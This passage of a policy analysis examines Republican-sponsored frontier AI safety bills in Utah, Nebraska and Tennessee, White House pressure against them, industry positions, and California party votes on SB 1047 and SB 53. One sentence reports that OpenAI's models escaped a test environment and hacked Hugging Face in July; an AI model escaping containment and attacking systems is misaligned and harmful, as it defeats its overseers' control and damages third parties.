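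Child safety also brought the bills allies. According to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026), seven members of the public spoke in favor of HB 286 at its hearing, most of them from groups such as Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US. In Nebraska, supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. These groups have influence with Republican legislators that a nonprofit concerned with bioweapons is unlikely to have.

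The two subjects also suit the same legal method. Both halves of these bills required companies to publish a plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Storer (2026) described the two together in *Introducer's Statement of Intent*, writing that companies would have to publish how they protected against "severe risks to children and the public".

The bills joined their frontier and child-safety halves in different ways. In Utah, the child-safety duties applied only to large frontier developers that ran a popular chatbot, so both halves covered the same few companies. Nebraska and Tennessee created a separate category of large chatbot providers, whether or not they trained frontier models. This category extended the bills to more companies, but it also meant that legislators could remove the frontier half and still have a working chatbot law.

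### Utah's HB 286 and the White House memo

Fiefia's bill was the closest of the four to SB 53. The committee-approved substitute, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used California's thresholds for computing power, revenue, deaths and damage. It required large developers to publish a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. The bill was tougher than SB 53 on repeat violations, raising the maximum penalty from $1 million for the first violation to $3 million for each later one. It also required a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors.

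The committee heard the bill on 27 January. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project helped Fiefia present it. Representatives of the Abundance Institute and the trade group TechNet spoke against it. The committee then approved it 8–0, with two members absent.

On 5 February the bill reached the House floor, where the majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, Utah's term for putting a bill on hold without a vote. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs issued a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", but gave no legal argument and suggested no changes to the text.

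Some news reports say the memo came before the House circled the bill (put it on hold). UPR reported that it had arrived "just days earlier". The dated history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House circled the bill first. The White House may still have played a role in the delay. Axios' *Scoop* on the Utah bill reported in mid-February that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it. Those conversations would have begun around the time the House circled the bill, so private pressure may have preceded the memo.

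The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has strongly supported Trump, was unconvinced. He pointed out that Sacks had also pushed to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China, which Toscano considered much more dangerous than Fiefia's bill.

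Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, responded to the White House at a summit in Washington by saying that "regulation should be left to the states". But he defended only part of HB 286. "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he said, and promised to step in once companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". The bill's catastrophic risk duties cover how a company develops and tests its model, which Cox seemed willing to leave alone.

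Fiefia told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue", and told Axios that he hoped to find common ground. House Speaker Mike Schultz said that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill.

According to the legislative record, HB 286 died in the House without a vote there, although some accounts say it died in the Senate. The bill moved from the floor calendar to the Rules Committee on 3 March. On 6 March, as the session ended, the House struck its enacting clause, the line that gives a bill legal force. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) gives the bill's last location as the "House file for bills not passed". Keith reported in December that Fiefia later described this as withdrawing the bill.

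The Senate version of the story probably comes from another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which dealt only with companion chatbots. It passed the House 68–1 on 20 February and failed in the Senate 12–15 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). A letter from the secretary of the Senate, Flowers (2026), confirms that HB 438 was the bill the Senate rejected. Its Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader, to whom the White House had addressed its objection to HB 286.

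### Nebraska's LB 1083

Storer is a Republican, although Nebraska's single-chamber legislature is officially nonpartisan. She introduced LB 1083 on 15 January 2026. The bill used SB 53's definition of catastrophic harm and its revenue threshold. It set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers, and let the attorney general update the definition of a frontier model each year.

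No one testified against the bill at its hearing on 9 February, and a representative of the attorney general's office spoke in favor of it. Storer then made it her priority bill, which improves a bill's chance of reaching the floor. On 18 March the trade group CCIA (2026) opposed the bill in a letter to Storer, warning that state rules on digital services could affect its members nationwide.

Six days later, the banking committee voted 7–0, with one senator absent, to advance the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in amended form. The amendment replaced all of Storer's text with a chatbot bill by Senator Dave Murman, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). The text that the senators approved contained no duties on catastrophic risk.

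The new text was no easier on companies. Murman's bill would have required chatbot platforms to put users' interests above their own profits and to keep minors away from chatbots with human-like features. Users and parents could have sued for $100 to $10,000 per incident, whereas Storer's bill left enforcement of its safety duties to the attorney general. The change is easier to explain as an objection to regulating frontier models specifically than as an attempt to reduce the burden on AI companies.

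The White House may have prompted the Nebraska amendment. Axios reported that White House officials talked to legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to push for changes. Some of its sources called the contact inappropriate pressure, while another described it as part of a wider conversation about the president's priorities. The evidence for federal influence in Nebraska is circumstantial, because nobody there has publicly attributed the amendment to the White House and the committee had also received objections from CCIA.

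The rewritten bill also failed when the legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Three days earlier, Nebraska had enacted a separate chatbot law, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, as part of another bill, according to Ungovr's *Nebraska* (2026). Storer is still pursuing the subject through a resolution she sponsored for a study of what Nebraska should do about AI's risks to public safety, listed in PRIA's *Interim study to examine the current status of artificial intelligence legislation*. This suggests that she had not included catastrophic risk only to accompany a bill about children.

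### Tennessee's SB 2171 and HB 1898

Tennessee's bill had the most Republican support. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) lists 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat for the House version and labels it a "Strong Partisan Bill". Three House panels approved the bill in March with no votes against. By contrast, only Democrats sponsored California's SB 1047.

On 6 April the trade group NetChoice (2026) submitted testimony to the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee, arguing that the bill would put Tennessee "on a collision course with federal AI policy". It also argued that the costs would fall hardest on start-ups, although even the bill's chatbot duties applied only to companies with more than $25 million in revenue.

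The White House intervened more openly here than in Nebraska. On 7 April, Yager told a committee, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House." He said a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill. He described what remained as "not a broad AI regulation bill" and said it regulated only chatbots, and no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer.

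The following week, by contrast, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) described a bill that still required large AI companies to publish plans for catastrophic risks, but defined those risks more narrowly. According to StateScoop, Doris told the state's AI Advisory Council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text before the Senate included its feedback.

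These accounts may describe different drafts. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists two Senate amendments from 30 March, one from 10 April and two from 14 April. Yager was explaining a change to his own bill, so his account is the better evidence of what the White House wanted, but it does not show what text either chamber considered a week later.

That uncertainty affects what can be inferred from the House's 94–0 vote to pass its version on 16 April, the only floor vote that any of the four bills received. Just before the final vote, the House adopted a further amendment, 92–1. If it matched the one Yager had described, the members were voting for a chatbot bill. The vote is therefore good evidence that Republicans support protecting children from chatbots, but doubtful evidence that they support frontier regulation.

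The House vote also came too late to help, because the Senate had sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee on 15 April. The Senate received the House bill on 20 April and took no vote on it. BillTrack50 lists SB 2171 as dead on 24 April.

| Bill | Republican sponsor | Furthest vote | Duties on catastrophic risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Sarah Lightner | Committee approval, September 2025 | Kept | Stalled in a House committee |
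| Utah HB 286 | Doug Fiefia | House committee, 8–0 | Kept | Died in the House, 6 March 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Tanya Storer | Committee, 7–0, on replacement text | Removed | Postponed indefinitely, 17 April 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 2171 / HB 1898 | Ken Yager, Jason Zachary | House floor, 94–0, on amended text | Removed, according to Yager; kept but narrowed, according to StateScoop | Died in the Senate, April 2026 |

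Louisiana's SB 474, the Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act, may be a fifth bill. LegiPlex lists it alongside SB 53 and the Tennessee bill as similar legislation. Its title suggests a focus on infrastructure, so it may not regulate frontier developers as the other four did.

Adding child-safety provisions did not protect the frontier duties in any of the three states where legislators tried it. The White House opposed Utah's whole bill, despite the exemption for child safety in Trump's order. Nebraska's committee kept the child-safety half of the bill and discarded the rest, and by Yager's account the same happened in Tennessee.

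### The letters from state legislators

Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reports that more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to President Trump on 3 March 2026 to protest the memo to Utah. They objected to officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs", and said that discouraging such laws undermined "a core constitutional principle that conservatives have long defended". They also argued that state action was needed to hold the technology industry accountable.

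These legislators were defending a particular frontier bill, unlike the senators who opposed the moratorium in 2025. The letter is the best evidence that Fiefia was not alone in his party. Still, the signers are a small share of the country's roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators, and signing a letter about federal interference is easier than voting for a regulation at home. Some signers also had other bills in mind. Thad Claggett of Ohio, who was sponsoring a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, said he would ask the White House for its views once the bill was ready, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*.

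A total of 203 legislators from 42 states signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act draft, so resistance to preemption had spread well beyond the states with frontier laws. This letter is weaker evidence about Republicans than the March one, because a signer from a Republican-led state could be a Democrat, and because a legislator could want to keep state authority over AI without wanting a frontier law.

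### Outside pressure or weak support at home

The sponsors' allies blame pressure from Washington. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, who had testified for HB 286, told Axios that the "mid-session attack memo" had caused enough confusion to doom the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that Republican legislators propose these rules because they believe in them, but that governors and speakers who "occupy a choke point" get intimidated.

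This explanation fits several of the facts. Committees in all four states approved a bill, and the failures came later, when leaders decided what would reach a vote or other members changed the text. In Utah, the White House only needed to persuade House leaders to leave a bill on hold, rather than persuade a majority. In Tennessee, the sponsor said that the White House was behind his amendment.

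But the sponsors' colleagues didn't fight very hard for the bills either. In Michigan, legislation stalled before the federal campaign against state bills reached individual legislators. Utah's senators rejected a chatbot bill that the House had passed almost unanimously, and Tennessee's Senate let its bill die even after Yager accepted the White House's changes. Federal pressure could have contributed to those two Senate decisions, but we would also expect them from legislators who like the idea of AI safety but rank it below other priorities.

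Committee approval is a poor measure of commitment for the same reason. Members risk little by advancing a colleague's bill in January when they expect others to decide its fate in March. Fiefia's announcement of HB 286 in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill. Utah's leaders set it aside without a recorded vote, although support on that scale should have made it hard to abandon.

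The bills also relied on outside help from the Secure AI Project, whose staff spoke in support of them in all four states. The four similar bills are therefore not independent signs of local demand. This help does not make the sponsors insincere, since national groups regularly write and promote bills for legislators of both parties.

Some Republicans who favor regulating AI reject the premise of frontier bills. Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote the AI law that Texas enacted in 2025, told Bloomberg Government that red and blue states disagreed over whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or to ban specific uses that nobody wants. He preferred the bans. Cox's distinction between developing a model and selling a chatbot to children also supports regulating particular uses. Neither man was repeating the White House's argument that states should wait for Congress, but they gave no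 reason to pass the catastrophic-risk half of Fiefia's bill.

White House pressure is also hard to separate from state leaders' own reluctance, because the White House has the most influence over leaders who already partly agree with it. In Florida, for example, Governor Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights," which was not a frontier bill. It passed the state Senate, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. He may have been deferring to Trump, or he may have disliked the bill himself.

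On the available evidence, White House pressure led Tennessee legislators to narrow their bill and probably helped to kill Utah's. It may also have affected the outcome in Nebraska, but it is unlikely to have done so in Michigan. In each state, the sponsors sincerely supported the frontier duties, but too few people defended the duties for them to survive opposition. No Republican-led chamber has held a floor vote on a text that clearly contained these duties, so a party gap cannot be calculated for these states, and there is no direct evidence of how most of their Republican legislators would vote.

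Fiefia told the December panel that Utah legislators were considering whether to require outside audits, and how to stop companies from choosing and paying friendly auditors. He may introduce another bill in 2027. If it requires audits, it will be stricter than his earlier bill, which the White House called unfixable.

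## The argument that the home of the labs matters more than party

No leading AI developer has its headquarters in any of the four states where Republicans sponsored frontier bills. California, which enacted the first frontier law, is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The pattern in the states might therefore depend on where the companies are and have little to do with party. People who make this argument draw opposite conclusions from it.

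### Two opposite predictions

In the leadership version, states that host AI companies regulate first. They have jurisdiction over the companies and access to experts who understand the technology. They also have leverage, because the companies depend on local workers and investors and would find it costly to leave. In the protection version, politicians in those states weaken or block frontier bills to shield an industry that brings them jobs, tax revenue and campaign donations.

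In September 2025, Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill* said that California's leadership made sense because most of the leading companies operate there, and that their presence also seemed to explain why Newsom hesitated to regulate them. It suggested that he wanted their campaign contributions, but gave no evidence of his motives.

The AI industry is concentrated in California. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the state had 15.7 percent of US AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8 percent in Texas and 5.8 percent in New York. Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups that year.

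Jurisdiction is the weakest part of the leadership version. SB 1047 would have applied to any company that did business in California and met its other thresholds, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* points out, so the state did not need to host a company to regulate it. Illinois has since regulated companies based elsewhere too. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, acknowledged in a Daily Herald opinion piece that the Illinois law applies to it.

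Expertise and leverage are more plausible advantages. But an industry also has leverage over the state that hosts it, because that state has more to lose if the industry leaves.

### California Democrats in Congress against SB 1047

The best-known evidence for the protection version is that nine California Democrats in the US House publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Their opposition appeared in several letters and statements, which journalists sometimes conflate.

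| Date in August 2024 | Letter or statement | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Letter to Scott Wiener | Zoe Lofgren |
| 13 August | Public statement | Ro Khanna |
| 15 August | Letter asking Newsom for a veto | Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa |
| By 19 August | Public statement | Nancy Pelosi |
| 19 August | Letter to Robert Rivas, speaker of the State Assembly | Lofgren and Eshoo |

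Pelosi, the former House speaker, did not sign the letter to Newsom. A San Francisco Chronicle report that GovTech republished named only four of the eight signers, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) listed them all in their letter to Rivas.

Lofgren gave the fullest reasons in her letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill, and that companies would have had to follow testing guidance that did not yet exist. She also thought Wiener was worrying about the wrong risks, because there was ample evidence of AI spreading misinformation and discriminating against people but little evidence of it causing mass casualties.

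She was also concerned about open-source models, which developers release for others to use and modify. She argued that if developers were liable for what strangers did with their models, they would stop releasing them, and the smaller companies that rely on such models would suffer.

A legislator in any state could have raised these objections, but her economic argument was specific to California. She wrote that "high tech innovation is the economic engine that drives California's prosperity," particularly in the Bay Area. She warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, as Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe. The first warning was weak, because a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have been covered if it did business in California. Withholding a model would have avoided the law, but the company would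 have given up the country's largest state market for that model.

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), Khanna introduced himself as "the representative from Silicon Valley" and said the bill would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses and "hurt California's spirit of innovation". He wanted to start with labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust law, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

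Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of California leading in AI. Politico had suggested a personal motive, since Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's House seat when she retired. According to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, Pelosi denied that her position had anything to do with elections.

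In his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener wrote that innovation and public safety were complementary goals and rejected the idea that safety would come at the economy's expense.

Several facts weaken the claim that the nine Democrats were simply protecting a home industry. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, even over strong opposition from some companies. They thought AI was different because the federal interest was greater, citing competition with China and the need for international agreements. Sacks and Cruz used a similar argument a year later. Members of Congress also have their own reason to want Congress to write the rules, and Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI.

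Their districts do not fit the theory well either. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, but the other five signers represented parts of Southern California or the Sacramento area. Pelosi did issue a prominent statement against the bill, but about 30 other California Democrats in the House neither signed the letter nor issued such a statement.

San Francisco is a particularly awkward case for this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there and proximity to them can't explain why three of the city's Democrats disagreed about the bill. Wiener, who represented the city in the State Senate, wrote the bill, and Pelosi, who represented it in Congress, opposed it. Mayor London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, wrote that the bill needed more work.

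Lofgren and Eshoo also supported the bill's whistleblower protections, its public reporting requirements and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research. All three provisions later appeared in some form in SB 53.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main objections when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large model would face the same strict standards whether it was doing something basic or making critical decisions in a high-risk setting.

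Newsom remained open to state regulation of catastrophic risk. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren praised the veto the same day but repeated that this was a federal issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

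Supporters of the protection version can point to the start of the message, where Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he thought the bill's requirements could burden these companies. He did warn about curtailing innovation, but he followed the count of companies with "I take seriously the responsibility to regulate this industry," which is closer to the leadership version.

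Business groups lobbying against the bill cited the state's economic position. In *Request for Veto* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and "untenable liability risks". After the veto, CalChamber thanked Newsom and said the bill would have endangered California's place as "the global hub of innovation". These statements show what business groups wanted, but not whether they changed Newsom's mind.

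Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose better rules. One leader was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Choosing a critic with a stake in the industry is some evidence for the protection version. Her co-leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

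### What had changed by SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. One of his objections to SB 1047, that it would miss smaller models, applied at least as strongly to SB 53, which used the same computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for an even smaller group of companies. SB 53 partly addressed this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year. Still, if this had been his main worry, he would have had little reason to sign the bill.

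The bigger change was that SB 53 mostly required disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes how legislators also narrowed the bill during 2025 "to address opposition concerns". In addition to dropping the planned audits and cutting the maximum penalty, they

- raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million,
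- removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered,
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and
- kept companies' risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view.

The concessions also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, roughly as Sacks and Cruz wanted Congress to bar California from doing. They are better evidence of industry influence than the veto, because the committee's staff attributed them to the bill's opponents. They fit a modest form of the protection version of the argument, in which companies get a bill weakened but don't stop it.

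Newsom also had political and expert support that he lacked in 2024. His working group published its report in June 2025, and its three leaders, including Li, said SB 53 moved toward the "trust but verify" approach they had recommended.

The situation in Washington had changed too. Newsom's veto message had cited work by the federal AI Safety Institute. A year later, his office said SB 53 was particularly important because of "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy". By then, Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Signing the bill let Newsom, a Democrat, draw a contrast with them, an incentive that both versions of the location argument leave out.

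Newsom's office repeated the figure of 32 leading companies when it announced the signing. He cited the industry's presence both when he vetoed a frontier bill and when he signed one, so the figure is little help in deciding which version of the argument is right.

### What the companies and trade groups did

Anthropic supported SB 53 after being more hesitant about SB 1047. In July 2024 it told Wiener that it could not support SB 1047 without amendments, and he accepted many of its suggestions. The amended bill no longer created a new state agency, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

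Anthropic then endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments, and became the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. A company that already publishes its safety policies gives up little by supporting such a law, although Anthropic also suggested requiring more detail about tests. It still thought federal rules would be better.

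The main trade groups opposed both California bills to varying degrees. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress joined SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) and later opposed SB 53. Their members included Amazon, Google and Meta. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed SB 53, while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

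OpenAI changed its position the most. In 2025 it signaled that it opposed California's approach, without naming SB 53. In April 2026 it was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which experts told Fortune (2026) took a markedly weak approach to companies' liability for catastrophes. Soon afterwards it supported SB 315, even though that bill required outside audits. MultiState described a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate.

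In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called the new strategy "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Without a federal law, states would pass laws that mirrored one another until these amounted to a national standard. He wanted the shared template to include published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits.

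Lehane also warned against "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws, and said that states should not handle significant national security risks or highly technical reviews. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described the state campaign as a backup plan, because the industry's push for a federal law was foundering. OpenAI's support for state laws is therefore compatible with wanting a single national rulebook, as Sacks does, though by a different route.

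In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one setting standards for AI auditors. Forkast News linked the company's shift to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had already endorsed SB 315 by then, so the incident can't explain why the shift began.

### Whether company positions track party

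Three of the companies' trade groups opposed both Republican and Democratic bills. If companies chose sides by party, their trade groups should have opposed Republican bills less than Democratic ones.

| Trade group | Democratic bills | Republican bill |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed Tennessee's SB 2171 |
| CCIA | Opposed SB 1047; opposed SB 53 unless amended | Opposed Nebraska's LB 1083 |
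| TechNet | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Opposed Utah's HB 286 |

The coalition against SB 1047 was also politically mixed. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), free-market groups such as R Street joined the Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as center-left. ALEC Action, the advocacy arm of a conservative network of state legislators, cited Newsom's own warnings about overregulating AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter on the bill cited Lofgren and Khanna, and CCIA (2024) cited Pelosi and the eight signers.

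The bill's supporters were also politically mixed. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and said the next month that California should probably pass SB 1047. Wiener said he and Musk were not fans of each other, but he welcomed the support.

Companies and trade groups thus seem to respond more to a bill's requirements than to its sponsor's party. Location does not predict their positions well either, since Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same city but took different sides in 2025. Legislators may still respond to party. A trade group can oppose a bill because of its cost, and Republicans can then accept the group's arguments more readily than Democrats.

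### The objection about a dominant party

A skeptic could say that this is weak evidence about the role of party, because Republicans have too few seats in California's legislature to stop a bill. Any dispute that affects the outcome has to be among Democrats. Even if every Republican legislator had opposed SB 1047 on principle, the public fight would still have been among Wiener, Pelosi and Newsom.

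A split among Democrats can't show that the two parties agree, so any gap between the parties has to be measured from roll-call votes. Nine Democrats in Congress could oppose a bill even as Democrats in the state legislature vote for it and Republicans there vote against it.

The split shows that frontier safety was not a test of party loyalty for Democrats in 2024. If it had been, a former House speaker and a governor with national ambitions would have had good reason to support their party's bill, or at least to keep quiet about their doubts. But public disagreement is also less risky for a dominant party. Pelosi could criticize Wiener's bill with little risk of handing Republicans a victory.

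The objection also suggests that party and location could both matter. Democratic control may determine whether a frontier bill reaches the governor, and the local industry may determine how much of it survives. The veto of SB 1047 and the weakening of SB 53 fit this account, and Governor Hochul's rewriting of New York's RAISE Act may fit it too. The two effects can't be separated using California alone, because it has both a Democratic trifecta and most of the leading labs. Illinois has a Democratic trifecta but no leading lab, and it is the only one of the three states whose law requires outside audits, as the protection version would predict.

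## How California's parties voted on SB 1047 and SB 53

The public fight over SB 1047 was mostly among Democrats, but roll-call votes also show how Republicans voted. The California Legislature held three floor votes on each of its two frontier bills. Each bill passed the Senate in May, passed the Assembly with amendments at the end of the session, then returned to the Senate for a concurrence vote on the Assembly's changes.

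Only Democrats sponsored the bills, four for SB 1047 and two for SB 53. Democrats also presented both bills on the Assembly floor, Steve Bennett in 2024 and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025. The votes varied much more than the sponsorship did.

| Vote | Text | Total | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, 21 May 2024 | Early version, with a new state agency | 32–1, 7 not voting | Total only | Total only | Unknown |
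| SB 1047, Assembly, 28 August 2024 | Final | 48–16, 15 not voting | 46 aye, 7 no, 9 not voting | 2 aye, 9 no, 6 not voting | 62 |
| SB 1047, Senate concurrence, 29 August 2024 | Final | 29–9, 2 not voting | Total only | Total only | At most 94 |
| SB 53, Senate, 28 May 2025 | No safety plans or incident reports | 37–0, 3 not voting | 27 aye, 3 not voting | 10 aye | −10 |
| SB 53, Assembly, 12 September 2025 | Final | 59–7, 14 not voting | 55 aye, 5 not voting | 4 aye, 7 no, 9 not voting | 72 |
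| SB 53, Senate concurrence, 13 September 2025 | Final | 29–8, 3 not voting | Probably 27 to 29 aye | Probably 8 no | Probably 70 to 97 |

The Assembly figures come from the official record, the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024, 2025). It lists members by name but not by party, so the party columns depend on matching each name to a party. Some early reports gave the Assembly vote on SB 53 as 45–7 instead of 59–7, probably because the Assembly lets members add their votes after the first count if the result stays the same.

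### The Assembly vote on SB 1047

Seven of the 16 Assembly members who voted against SB 1047 were Democrats: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Another seven Democrats attended that day but did not vote on the bill: Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. Two more, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were out sick.

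Forty-six of the 62 Democrats (74 percent) and two of the 17 Republicans (12 percent) voted aye. The two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, left the Assembly later that year, so neither had to defend the vote in another Assembly campaign. The bill needed 41 votes and would have passed without them.

Most of the abstentions look deliberate. Every member present, including the seven Democrats and six Republicans who did not vote on SB 1047, voted for the housing bill just before it and voted again on the bill just after it.

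Assembly Democrats from districts near the AI labs were no more likely than others to oppose the bill, which is rough evidence against the argument that politicians protect a home industry. Low represented part of Silicon Valley, but the other six Democratic opponents came from the Central Valley, Sacramento, Ventura County, Los Angeles and Orange County. Both of San Francisco's Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for the bill, as did Marc Berman, who represented Palo Alto, and Ash Kalra, who represented part of San Jose. However, an industry can influence legislators from anywhere in the state.

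Most Assembly Republicans supported some regulation of AI. Less than an hour before the vote on SB 1047, the Assembly voted 73–0 to pass SB 942, which requires large providers of generative AI to help people detect AI-generated content. Fifteen of the 17 Republicans voted for it. They included eight of the nine who voted against SB 1047, so those eight objected to something more specific in SB 1047 than state rules for AI companies.

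The Senate concurred the next day, 29–9. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Scott Wiener's office, called this "a bipartisan vote" but gave no names. The Senate then had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans. If the nine noes were the nine Republicans, the vote was not bipartisan and the party gap was 94 points. If any Republican voted aye, at least one Democrat must have voted no, and the gap was at most 79 points.

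### The same Republicans a year later

In the Assembly, Democratic support rose from 74 percent on SB 1047 to 92 percent on SB 53, a much milder bill. Republican support also rose, from 12 percent to 20 percent. The gap between the parties still widened, from 62 points to 72, because Democratic support rose more.

No Assembly Democrat voted against SB 53. Of the seven Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, four were still members. Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia voted for SB 53, and Bains did not vote. The other Democrats who did not vote were Jesse Gabriel, Corey Jackson, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos.

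The four Republicans who voted for SB 53 were Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. The seven no votes came from Carl DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo, David Tangipa and Greg Wallis. The remaining nine Republicans did not vote, although all nine voted on the gambling bill that the Assembly took up immediately before.

Twelve Republicans were in the Assembly for both votes, so changes in how those twelve voted can't come from changes in who won elections.

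| On SB 1047 | On SB 53 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| No | Aye | Dixon, Sanchez |
| No | Did not vote | Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Joe Patterson, Tri Ta |
| No | No | Hoover, Wallis |
| Did not vote | Did not vote | Phillip Chen, Heath Flora, James Gallagher, Tom Lackey |

Among these twelve, no votes fell from eight to two, and no one moved toward opposition. We would expect this from legislators who objected to the content of SB 1047 and found less to object to in SB 53. If they had been reacting mainly to the party label, they would have had no reason to soften, since Wiener wrote both Democratic bills.

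The eight newer Republicans were more hostile. Five voted no, two voted aye and one, Leticia Castillo, did not vote. They could have been reacting to a party label, or they could have been more conservative about regulation than the members they replaced, but one vote isn't enough evidence to tell which.

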